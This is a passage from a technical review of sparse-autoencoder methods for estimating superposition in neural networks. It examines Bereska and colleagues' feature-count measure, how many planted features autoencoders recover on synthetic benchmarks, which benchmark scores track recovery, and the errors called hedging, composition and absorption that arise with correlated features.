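Bereska and colleagues call F a proxy for the complexity of a representation and do not claim that it is a literal number of features. They recommend using it to compare networks measured with identical SAE settings. In their view, changing the settings shifts all the values but leaves the comparison valid. Much of the objection about scale therefore does not apply to their main use of F. It does apply when they treat F/N = 1 as the boundary of superposition, because that boundary depends on the absolute value of F.

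The validation gives some support for using F to compare networks. If the estimates and the reference values followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.94 would mean that F ranks two randomly chosen networks correctly about 89 per cent of the time. Networks with similar counts would be harder to rank. The validation also covers only networks of the same size that differ in sparsity, whereas the paper also compares networks that differ in training method, width and task.

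Identical SAE settings can also have different effects on two networks if their activations differ in scale. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's, an SAE can use the same dictionary with latent values ten times as large. The squared reconstruction error then grows a hundredfold but the L1 penalty only tenfold, so an L1 coefficient of 0.1 on the larger activations has the same effect as 0.01 on the smaller ones. Unlike the Frobenius measure, the entropy formula doesn't depend on scale, but the SAE that supplies its input does unless the activations are first normalized to the same scale.

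### Penalty and dictionary size

Sensitivity tests varied the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 10, the number of input features from 8 to 32, and the dictionary size from 2 to 32 times the layer's width. The correlation with the reference stayed high in most configurations. It fell when the strongest L1 penalty suppressed features, when the dictionary was too small, when the toy network was too small or too large to train reliably, and when a very large dictionary split features.

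This sweep varied the number of planted features, but the reported result is how well F correlates with the reference in each setting. That does not show whether F rises in proportion when the number of features goes from 8 to 32. F can also shift a lot while the correlation stays stable. For example, if a wider dictionary split every latent in two in all the networks, every value of F would double and the correlation would be unchanged.

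Bereska and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size on F itself with a task called multi-task sparse parity. Each input has 12 random bits, in three groups of four, and three more numbers that specify which group to use. The network has to determine whether the chosen group contains an odd or an even number of ones. The SAEs read a hidden layer with 64 neurons and had between 32 and 1,024 latents. For each configuration, they used five random seeds and trained three SAEs per seed.

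Of the four L1 coefficients tested, only 0.1 and 1 gave a usable plateau in F as the dictionary grew. With 0.01, F kept growing across all the sizes tested, which the paper attributes to the SAE splitting features into ever finer parts. With 10, F also levelled off, but the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

A plateau shows that F no longer depends on the dictionary's size, which is an advantage over counting latents. But the plateau may be at the wrong number, since too strong a penalty also produces a plateau, only a lower one. The experimenters chose the task but not the features the network learned. The network might represent the 12 bits separately, the number of ones in each group, or each of the 48 combinations of a group and its four bits, so there is no single correct count to compare the plateau with.

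The growth in F at 0.01 is easier to interpret because the trained networks were the same at every dictionary size, so the increase must come from the SAE. A researcher can repeat this check on a real network, without knowing the true features, by widening the dictionary until F stops changing. The check can show that the penalty is too weak, but the researcher would need other evidence to know whether it is too strong.

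### Compiled programs

Tracr is a compiler that translates human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, so the transformer's computation is known. Bereska and colleagues compiled two programs with it, one that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it. The sequences contained up to five symbols from a vocabulary of five. The compiled reversal program used 45 dimensions.

They compressed the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions with a learned matrix and added a ReLU, as in the toy network. They also trained transformers with matching architectures from scratch. For each setting, they trained an SAE with 100 latents and calculated F.

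Both kinds of transformer had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. At its original width, the reversal program had about 0.3 effective features per dimension. As compression reduced the width, this ratio rose to 1 but never went above it. Once the width fell below the original count of effective features, the count fell with the width, and the transformer's performance declined and then collapsed.

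Bereska and colleagues hoped to use these programs to test F at several levels of superposition, but the programs never entered superposition. The researchers suggest this is because the features fire on too many inputs. Reversing or sorting a sequence uses much of the same information every time, so overlap between features would cause errors on most inputs.

The result is still useful as a negative control. With 100 latents, F could have risen far above the number of dimensions, but it did not. The performance figures support the result independently, because measuring them requires no SAE. If the transformer could pack 12 features into eight dimensions, it should have kept working at that width.

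However, the programs cannot show that F measures superposition correctly when it is present. A simple count of the dimensions that the activations occupy also never exceeds N, and it could follow the same curve. No separate count of the programs' features confirms the values of 12 and 10. Bereska and colleagues suggest that F may be meaningful as an absolute number in tightly constrained settings like this one, and F's agreement with the drop in performance makes that plausible for these two programs.

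### Errors of the autoencoder and errors of the formula

Bereska and colleagues conclude from their sweep that the failures come from how the toy networks and SAEs were trained, not from the measure. This is reasonable when the penalty silences real features or the dictionary has too few latents, because the shares are then wrong before the formula is applied, and a better SAE would improve the result.

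The distinction is less helpful on a real network, where the shares have to come from an SAE. In the toy networks, the settings that failed could be identified by comparison with the known weights. Without those weights, a researcher couldn't tell from the value of F whether the dictionary was good or bad. The whole estimation procedure therefore needs testing, including the choice of penalty and width.

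Even with a perfect dictionary, F is lower when features are unequally active, and it drops when the network adds a dominant feature. Both effects follow from the formula. They are errors only if F is supposed to equal the literal number of features.

The SAE creates duplicate latents, and the formula counts each one in full. One possible repair is to replace pᵢ inside the logarithm with the sum of all the latents' shares, each weighted by that latent's similarity to latent i. Two identical latents would then count as one. Ecologists make a similar adjustment for closely related species. But the repair would also remove part of the superposition that F is meant to measure, because features in superposition have similar directions. If similarity is the cosine, with negative values set to zero, the five equally active features of a pentagon would count as only 3.1.

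Bereska and colleagues tried to identify duplicates by looking at which latents fire together. They report abandoning an analysis of the latents' covariance matrix, the table of how each pair varies together, because its rank could not exceed N, so it could never reveal more than N features. That limit holds for linear functions of the activations, but the ReLU makes the latents nonlinear. In the example of two rare features on one axis, the latents ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) never fire together, and neither is a linear function of the other. Their covariance matrix therefore has rank 2, although the layer has only one dimension.

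The approach therefore remains open, but firing patterns would not identify every duplicate. Copies of a feature always fire together if they share its strength and never do if they take turns, but two separate features can also follow either pattern.

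## What share of planted features do sparse autoencoders recover, and which do they miss?

The accuracy of F depends on how many planted features the autoencoder finds. Two projects from February 2026 measured the share recovered in tests with thousands of features, compared with 20 in Bereska and colleagues' toy networks. It ranged from nearly all to almost none, depending on the type of autoencoder and how evenly the features fired.

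In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature had a random direction and a strength of around 1 when active, and an average of 20 were active on each input. Every autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching two numbers that a researcher would normally have to guess.

They used two sets of firing rates. In the first, every feature fired on 0.625 per cent of inputs. In the second, the rates had a long tail, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to 6.3 per cent. The table shows the share of planted features that each type recovered.

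| Autoencoder | Equal rates | Long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The closest of 3,200 random latents would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.34 with a given feature, so chance does not inflate these figures. The revised abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the failure for only three of the four architectures, so the paper doesn't support a general claim that sparse autoencoders find under a tenth of the features. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions, so missing information doesn't explain why the other three architectures failed.

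### Good reconstruction without the features

With equal rates, the three failing autoencoders still had an explained variance of about 0.67. Explained variance is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Korznikov and colleagues note that researchers would usually consider 0.67 reasonably strong reconstruction.

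A dictionary can explain almost as much variance without recovering any planted features. Along any axis, the sum of 20 random directions has values that roughly follow a bell curve. Suppose a dictionary has two latents pointing in opposite directions along each of the 100 axes, and keeps the 20 largest values on each input. In a bell curve, the largest fifth of values (ignoring sign) accounts for about 65 per cent of the variance. So 200 latents that match no planted feature would explain about as much variance as the trained autoencoders did with 3,200. The autoencoders may not have learned this solution, but their explained variance is not evidence that they learned a better one.

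### The rare features go missing

With long-tailed rates, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they recovered were common. Matryoshka found slightly more mid-frequency features than the others but missed some of the most common.

The firing rates help explain the bias. The most frequent 8 per cent of features each fire on more than about 3 per cent of inputs and together produce about 55 per cent of all firings. The rarest 35 per cent each fire on fewer than one input in 10,000 and together produce less than 0.2 per cent. Training minimises the average error, and learning a rare feature barely reduces it.

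The 43 per cent of features that TopK recovered would account for about 99 per cent of all firings if they were the most common ones. But its reconstruction missed more than a quarter of the variance, so finding good directions was not enough to reconstruct the activations accurately. The encoder is probably the weak point. By the formula used for Conjecture's data, interference is nearly half the strength of an average active feature here, compared with about a sixth in Conjecture's data. If an encoder simply projects the activation onto each planted direction, about 50 absent features will read as high as an average active one on a typical input. Korznikov and colleagues scored only directions, so their recovery rates don't measure how accurately the latents fire.

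A superposition estimator has two correct answers on the long-tailed data. The planted count is 3,200, or 32 features per dimension. F computed from the planted features' true activity is about 880, or about 9 per dimension, because the rare features contribute little to it. A BatchTopK dictionary with no dead latents would have a live count of exactly 3,200, but only because the experimenters chose that width, and more than nine in ten of its latents would be wrong.

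### Why TopK did better

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK leads because its strict limit of k latents on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number of latents vary from input to input.

The features fire independently, so the number active varies from about 11 to 29 on most inputs, and about nine inputs in ten have a number other than 20. BatchTopK can adjust to this variation, unlike TopK. If TopK's strict limit is what helps, it must help by constraining training rather than by matching the data.

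In a partial test reported in an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four types on SynthSAEBench and scored recovery by MMCS. The benchmark's features are correlated and have an active count of 34.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
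| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK led again, but two details fit poorly with the explanation. If the looser limits had let the other types settle on attractive alternatives, those alternatives should have reconstructed the activations at least as well as TopK's solution. They did worse at both values of k. This looks more like training that stalled before it reached a good solution. Also, relaxing TopK's limit from 20 to 100 latents improved its recovery, although 100 is about three times the true active count. (The comparison isn't clean, because 20 is too low, which can also damage recovery.)

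A more direct test would keep the data, the width and the average active count the same, and vary only the number of inputs over which BatchTopK applies its limit. With a batch of one input, BatchTopK is the same as TopK. If strictness is the cause, recovery should fall steadily as the batch grows.

Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simple synthetic data, because TopK did not stand out on a language model. But TopK also leads on SynthSAEBench, so its advantage is not limited to independent features. The language-model comparison also can't establish whether the advantage is an artefact, because it relies on scores that, as Korznikov and colleagues themselves argue, do not show whether an autoencoder has found the true features.

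### Half-random autoencoders on a language model

That comparison used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders and three kinds whose training they deliberately restricted. The first kind keeps its decoder directions fixed at random values, the second does the same with its encoder weights, and the third must keep each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

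For BatchTopK, the third kind scored 0.73 at changing one fact in the model's output without changing others, against 0.72 for the ordinary autoencoder. With fully random decoder directions, the score fell to about 0.55. But on a test of predicting a concept from one latent, random directions scored 0.69, against 0.72 for the ordinary autoencoder. The handicapped autoencoders came close to the ordinary ones but generally did not match them. The ordinary ones did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of the 60 comparisons on these two tasks, with three seeds each.

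The constrained autoencoder can learn a good deal about real features. Its directions can turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, because the constraint allows a cosine as low as 0.8, although Shi and colleagues describe them as barely moving. A latent that starts at right angles to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while the closest of 73,728 random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.1. The autoencoder with fully random directions is a cleaner baseline, and its results show that the one-latent test hardly depends on learned decoder directions.

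*Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is a reply to *AxBench* rather than to this work. *AxBench* is a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple methods at steering a model towards a chosen topic. The abstract of *Steering LLMs?* calls the paper a partial rebuttal and reports that autoencoders perform about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, when researchers select and label the latents properly. This is evidence that some latents are useful for steering, but it doesn't measure how many true features a dictionary contains.

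### Planting correlation and hierarchy

Features fire independently in Korznikov and colleagues' own data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, to include two kinds of dependence between features.

To decide which features fire on an input, the program draws a number gᵢ for each feature from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Feature i fires if gᵢ exceeds a threshold chosen to give the right firing rate. To correlate the features, the program builds these numbers partly from 25 random values that all features share:

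gᵢ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ εₖ + √δᵢ ηᵢ

Here εₖ is the k-th shared value, ηᵢ is a random value for feature i alone, and Fᵢₖ is the weight of εₖ for feature i. The program draws these weights from a bell curve with standard deviation s and sets δᵢ so that gᵢ keeps a variance of 1. Two features with similar weights tend to exceed their thresholds on the same inputs.

The standard setting, s = 0.1, makes these correlations weak. The correlation between gᵢ and gⱼ is the sum of FᵢₖFⱼₖ over the shared values, and its typical size is s²√25, or 0.05. At a correlation of +0.05, two features that each fire on 1 per cent of inputs fire together about 40 per cent more often than if they were independent. About half the pairs have a negative correlation and fire together less often than independent features would.

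Hierarchy makes features depend on each other more strongly. The program arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with three levels below its root and four children per parent. A child can fire only when its parent does, as a feature for golden retrievers might fire only when a feature for dogs does. At most one of the four siblings can fire on an input, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.

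These rules would make children much rarer than intended, so the program raises their initial rates. Suppose a parent should fire on 20 per cent of inputs and each of its four children on 2 per cent. Each child must then fire on 10 per cent of the inputs where its parent fires, so the program raises its initial rate from 2 per cent to 10. The program then multiplies that rate by 1.3, because the child's three siblings, at 10 per cent each, will sometimes displace it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the correction as approximate.

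The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. A billion features are estimated to overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The interference on a given input is a little over a fifth of a typical feature's strength, which is lower than in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

### Autoencoders against supervised probes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples. They varied the active count from 15 to 45 and used five seeds for each setting. The Matryoshka autoencoder had the best F1, about 0.88.

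They also trained a supervised probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using labels that recorded when the feature was present. Each probe compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974. The encoder of a JumpReLU autoencoder also compares a weighted sum with a threshold for each latent, so it could detect the common features accurately with the right weights and thresholds, but the autoencoders failed to learn these without labels.

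The comparison favours the probes in two ways. Each probe had its own threshold, tuned to maximise F1, whereas a latent counted as firing at any value above zero. The probes also only had to detect features from a fixed list, while the 4,096 latents had to help reconstruct 12,288 others as well.

Matryoshka had the best F1 and MCC but poor explained variance, while Matching Pursuit had the best explained variance but poor F1 and MCC. As in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, reconstruction was therefore a poor indicator of recovery, and choosing the architecture with the best reconstruction would have meant choosing one with poor recovery.

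The two teams disagree about Matryoshka, which came last of four types when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over planted features instead of matched latents, and they tested only two targets, one below and one far above the range of 25 to 45 that covers most of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also added a training term that revives Matryoshka's dead latents in each group separately, and found that it improved the results. Because of these differences, neither ranking reliably shows which architecture recovers the most features in general.

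### Matching Pursuit and overlapping features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the 16,384 features. As overlap rose, explained variance fell for most autoencoders but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell.

If an active feature has no latent, Matching Pursuit picks another latent that overlaps with it by chance. In 1,536 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 unrelated directions has a cosine of about 0.1 with the missing feature, and picking it removes about 1 per cent of that feature's squared length. In 256 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.23, and picking that direction removes about 5 per cent. The same number of picks therefore removes more of the error when features overlap more, even if none of the chosen latents belongs to an active feature.

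Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that a more flexible encoder can overfit accidental overlaps, and suggest this may be why simple linear encoders are hard to beat. The runs with fewer dimensions also used fewer training samples because their autoencoders were smaller, but the reduction was the same for all five types, so it doesn't explain why Matching Pursuit moved in the opposite direction.

### Changing one property at a time

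An appendix reports experiments that vary the other properties of the data, with the autoencoders' active count at 25 unless stated otherwise. Matryoshka generally kept the best F1 and MCC, and Matching Pursuit kept the best explained variance. However, some of the changes were smaller than they appear.

To test the effect of correlated features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised s from 0 to 0.25. Explained variance rose for every type of autoencoder except Matryoshka, which had more dead latents, and F1 fell slightly. MCC showed no clear trend. They attribute the better reconstruction and worse F1 to latents that mix correlated features.

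However, the experiment did not test strong correlations. The program scales down all the weights when the shared values would account for more than 99 per cent of any feature's variance. With 16,384 features and 25 shared values, this should happen once s exceeds about 0.125, so higher settings produce the same correlations as 0.125, and the typical correlation never rises above about 0.08. The small effect on F1 therefore shows only that autoencoders tolerate weak correlations.

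In a related test, varying the number of shared values, r, from 1 to 100 with s at 0.075 had almost no effect. By the formula above, the typical correlation is s²√r, so it rises from about 0.006 to 0.056 over that range. This is a tenfold increase in strength, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that varying r changes the pattern of correlation and not its strength. As before, the test covered only weak correlations.

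To vary firing rates, they multiplied them all by the same factor and adjusted the autoencoders' active count to match. The autoencoders' ranking stayed much the same, and only Matching Pursuit explained more variance when more features fired. Because the active count changed with the rates, the experiment doesn't test an autoencoder with the wrong active count. Multiplying every rate by the same factor also keeps the ratio between common and rare features' firing rates unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of the long tail that hurt recovery in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

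Varying the strength of features had a larger effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of feature strength from 0.5 to 10, where the average strength is between 4 and 5. For every autoencoder, MCC improved while F1 and explained variance fell. They suggest that occasional very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to find, while weak firings become hard to tell from interference. L1 autoencoders, the oldest type, had the best MCC at high variation, but they could not explain why.

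Part of the fall in F1 probably comes from how the benchmark defines firing. When firing strengths are drawn with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of them are negative. The program replaces these with zero, so those firings add nothing to the activation. If the score still counts them as firings, as the paper's definition implies, even a perfect detector has a recall of about 67 per cent and an F1 of about 0.8.

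The last variation used deeper trees, with six levels below the root and two children per parent. The pattern was the same as in the standard benchmark, with L1 doing poorly on every measure.

### What a narrow dictionary can show

These dictionaries have 4,096 latents, so a count of live latents can't exceed that number, however many features the experimenter planted. F can't exceed it either, because the exponential of the entropy is never greater than the number of latents. If each match needs its own latent, the dictionaries can recover at most 25 per cent of the 16,384 planted features.

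A narrow dictionary's MCC and F1 measure the quality of the latents it has. Chanin reports MCC values from 0.56 to 0.79 for 35 autoencoders trained on the benchmark. If a latent has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with its feature, that feature accounts for about 62 per cent of the latent's squared length, and the other 38 per cent lies in other directions. So even the best of these dictionaries did not give a clean list of 4,096 features.

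A narrow dictionary causes some of this mixing, because an autoencoder with too few latents can reduce its error by making one latent represent parts of several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat this as part of the problem that a better autoencoder should solve, which is reasonable for comparing architectures. But an F1 of 0.88 then combines the effect of a narrow dictionary with the effects of overlap, correlation and hierarchy, and only runs at several widths could separate them.

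The choice of score also matters more when the dictionary is narrow. A dictionary that perfectly recovered 4,096 of the 16,384 planted features would have an MMCS of only about 0.36 over all of them, because each missing feature has a cosine of about 0.14 with its closest latent. If each latent were instead an equal mixture of four features, with every feature in one mixture, the cosine between each feature and its latent would be about 0.5, and so would the MMCS. The score would therefore be higher for a dictionary with no correct latents than for one in which every latent is correct.

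### Which benchmark scores track recovery

On a language model, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. In May 2026, Chanin tested whether three of these scores rise and fall with true recovery, using the 35 trained autoencoders (five architectures at seven active counts) and a few artificial ones with known quality.

Chanin built a synthetic version of each score:

- Sparse probing picks the few latents most useful for detecting a planted feature, or a logical combination of features, and trains a classifier on them.
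- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for detecting one feature, and checks whether this harms detection of that feature more than detection of its siblings.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two features always occur together, removes the latents linked to the unwanted one, and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

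The table shows the rank correlation of each score with MCC. A value of 1 means the score ranks the autoencoders in the same order as MCC. The three numbers in brackets show how many latents the classifier used or the test removed.

| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
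| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

All four rows concern the 4,096 most common features, which Chanin assumed the autoencoders would learn. Sparse probing tracked MCC best. It tracked F1 less well because the classifier learns its own threshold and can ignore a latent's faint false firings. It also stopped distinguishing between autoencoders long before recovery was perfect. With 16 latents, probing accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

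TPP had no relation to MCC at its usual setting of 10 latents. It correlated more strongly with MCC on rarer features that the autoencoders were not expected to learn (0.42 to 0.75), although a good score should show no relation there. SCR looked acceptable at its usual setting of 10 latents, but it ranked 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders above an artificial one with perfect latents. Its correlation with MCC at that setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across modified versions of the benchmark. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both TPP and SCR.

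Two other popular scores need natural language, so Chanin could not check them against planted features. One measures how well a written description predicts when a latent fires, and the other is the fact-editing test on which Korznikov and colleagues' constrained autoencoder matched the ordinary one. Chanin tried both on Gemma 2 2B with an autoencoder whose weights were entirely random. It scored 0.29 on fact editing, compared with 0.70 for a trained autoencoder, and 0.69 on description, compared with 0.79. Fact editing therefore clearly separates trained from untrained autoencoders, but whether it also ranks trained ones by how many true features they recover remains untested.

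## What goes wrong when features fire together?

In most of the tests so far, the planted features fire independently, and SynthSAEBench adds only weak correlations. In real data, many features tend to occur together, such as fur, ears and eyes, or windows and doors. Others exclude each other. For example, a shape can't be both a circle and a square. Both kinds of dependence change how a network arranges its features and cause errors in the dictionary used to recover them.

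### How a network arranges dependent features

Elhage and colleagues built toy networks with correlated and anticorrelated sets of features. In a correlated set, all the features fire on the same inputs, each with its own strength. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature fires on any input.

The networks put correlated features at right angles to each other where they could. Where they had too little room, they put these features close together rather than opposite each other. They tended to put anticorrelated features in opposite directions.

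The two kinds of overlap cause errors on different inputs. If two features have opposite directions, the ReLU removes the interference when only one fires, but they cancel when both do. This arrangement is the worst for features that always fire together, and it causes no error for features that never do, however often each one fires. If two features have similar directions, either one firing alone also raises the other's output. Features that always fire together avoid this false signal. Each still makes the other's output too high, but the network can partly correct this by shortening their vectors.

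Superposition doesn't always require sparse features. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) gave a toy network two anticorrelated sets, {x₁, x₂} and {y₁, y₂}, with exactly one feature from each set active on every input. Each feature fired on half the inputs, yet the network represented all four in two dimensions, as two opposite pairs. It could do this because mutually exclusive features can share an axis without error at any density, although the researchers were surprised to see it with such dense features.

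In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, Elhage and colleagues found that the features within each set were almost at right angles to each other, although the whole network was in superposition. If real networks do the same, an estimator's result depends on which inputs are used. Given only images of animals, an estimator might correctly count no more features than the layer has dimensions, even though the layer represents many more in total.

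### When two features share one direction

If a network has room for only one of two correlated features, a and b, it represents their sum, along (a + b)/√2, and drops the difference. Elhage and colleagues showed how this happens with three correlated pairs in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, the six features formed a hexagon, with each pair side by side. As the features became less sparse, the two features in each pair moved closer together until they shared a direction.

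The sum is a good substitute for the two features. If both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the pair rarely fires, the sum carries 87.5 per cent of the pair's variance, and the network loses only the other 12.5 per cent.

The right count is then unclear, as in McGrath's "confused feature" regime. Counting vectors longer than 1/2 gives two features, while summing the squared weights gives one. The activations contain only the sum of the two features, so no method can separate them using the activations alone, and the fair reference for an estimator is a count of one.

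A partial collapse is harder to score. If two feature vectors are 20 degrees apart, a single latent halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with each. It passes a 0.9 threshold for both, although the network still distinguishes the two features. An experimenter who plants correlated features should therefore report the angles between the trained vectors as well as their lengths.

Stopping training early can also leave a network with fewer distinct directions than its data would support. Given two correlated sets of three features to represent in three dimensions, the toy network first learned a linear solution like that of principal component analysis, and only later learned a better one. In the most common final arrangement, each axis held one feature from each set, in opposite directions.

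Synthetic activations avoid collapse because the experimenter fixes the directions. The remaining errors come from the dictionary and can occur even when every planted direction is present in the activations.

### Hedging: one latent for two correlated features

A dictionary with too few latents has to leave some features out. Ideally, each latent would match only one feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that if the features are correlated, a latent can reduce reconstruction error by mixing in part of a feature that has no latent. They call this feature hedging.

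Suppose one linear latent has to cover two features at right angles, f₁ with variance 0.2 and f₂ with variance 0.1, and their covariance is 0.05. The latent reconstructs best when it points along the direction of greatest variance. The angle θ between that direction and f₁ satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 × covariance / (variance of f₁ − variance of f₂) = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1

so 2θ is 45 degrees and θ is 22.5 degrees. The latent's cosine similarity is 0.92 with f₁ and 0.38 with f₂. A latent exactly along f₁ would leave an error of 0.1, and the tilted one leaves 0.079.

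With a threshold of 0.9, a test would count f₁ as recovered and f₂ as missed. It wouldn't show that about 15 per cent of the latent's squared length lies along f₂. The result is also fragile. If the covariance were 0.07, the angle would be 27 degrees and the larger cosine 0.89, so the recovery rate would fall from one half to zero. The number of live latents would be one in both cases.

Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with a single latent on two features at right angles in 50 dimensions. Each feature had a strength of 1 when active, and f₁ fired on a quarter of inputs. The table shows how the latent changed with the dependence between the features.

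| Dependence | f₂ fires when f₁ does | f₂ fires when f₁ doesn't | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | f₁ alone |
| Hierarchy | 20% | never | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some f₂ with a weak L1 penalty, f₁ alone with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some f₂ |

In the hierarchy, the latent's cosine with f₂ was about a quarter of its cosine with f₁. The formula above gives the same ratio and an angle of 14 degrees for these firing rates, so the linear example describes the trained autoencoder well.

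A stronger L1 penalty fixed the problem only in the positive-correlation case. In that case, a latent that includes some f₂ also fires when f₂ appears alone, and the penalty increases the loss for this extra firing. In the hierarchy, f₂ never appears alone, so including it causes no extra firing. A negative component of f₂ doesn't cause extra firing either.

A dictionary with one latent per feature correctly recovered both the positively and the negatively correlated features. In this small test, correlation therefore caused errors only when the dictionary had fewer latents than features.

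To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it. As a control, they trained the original for the same time without adding latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. The researchers measured how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new latents and subtracted their movement along 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the difference was above zero at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much higher at widths of 4,096 and below.

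The measure is only indirect evidence. Learned latents probably lie in the directions where activations vary most, so ordinary drift during training could follow the new latents more than random ones. Adding 64 latents also enlarges the narrowest dictionary by half but the widest by only 0.1 per cent, which may account for part of the decline with width. One case fits the explanation well, though. A single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 fired on style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

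Researchers compare dictionaries of different widths to look for the right width, and hedging makes those comparisons less reliable too. If a latent's direction shifts whenever a correlated feature gets its own latent, its versions at two widths will match less closely, even if both mainly represent the same feature.

### Composition: a latent for a frequent combination

A different error can occur in a wider dictionary, where a latent may represent a combination of features. Anders and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on their two-dimensional network, in which two x features point in opposite directions along one axis and two y features do the same along the other. The autoencoders mostly learned the four diagonals, one for each combination of an x and a y feature, instead of the four feature directions.

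The L1 penalty is lower for the diagonals. If x₁ and y₁ both have strength 1, the values of two separate latents add up to 2, while a single latent along the diagonal has a value of √2, or about 1.41. With independent strengths a and b, the separate latents add up to a + b. The diagonal dictionary usually needs two active latents as well, and their values add up to √2 times the larger strength. For strengths uniform between 0 and 1, the average total is 1 for separate latents and 0.94 for the diagonals. This is only 6 per cent lower, yet the autoencoders learned the diagonals more cleanly with independent strengths than with equal ones.

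Readers of the post questioned whether this was a failure. When x and y always have the same strength, every activation lies on a diagonal, so one latent per combination is the natural description of the data. Evan Anders agreed, writing that the dataset's true features were not the ones he had intended. One reader attributed the preference for these latents to the penalty on activity. This is a better explanation than the reader's other argument, that the diagonals are the principal axes of both datasets, because the variance is the same in every direction and neither dataset has principal axes.

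The objection is weaker when the features' strengths are independent. The activations then fill a square whose sides run parallel to the true features, so they contain evidence of the intended directions, but the L1 penalty doesn't use it.

Anders and colleagues then changed the data so that 75 per cent of inputs contained a single feature. More autoencoders found the true features, but not reliably. They attribute the composed latents to the penalty, but it can't be the reason here, because it favours the true features. A single feature of strength a incurs a penalty of a with its own latent and √2 a with two diagonal ones. Over this mixture of inputs, the average penalty is 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals, and it becomes lower for the true features once about 22 per cent of inputs contain a single feature. The remaining composed latents are more likely to come from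 training that got stuck in a worse solution. Demian Till, whose earlier post had predicted composed latents, made a similar point about the first experiment, in which many autoencoders had not reached the best solution for their own loss.

In this example, the count is right although the dictionary is wrong. The dictionary has four live latents for four features, but each latent's highest cosine with a feature is 0.71, so none passes a 0.9 threshold. The counts match only because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. Anders and colleagues took their design from an example with three shapes and five colours, where a latent for each combination would give 15 latents for eight features. If all the combinations were equally common, F would also be 15. They expected the problem to fade as the sets grow, because each combination becomes rarer than its features, but they didn't test this.

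### Absorption: a general latent with exceptions

A dictionary can also go wrong when one feature implies another. Chanin and others described this error, called feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). For example, a latent might appear to detect cities in the United States but fail to activate for New York and Detroit, each of which has its own latent.

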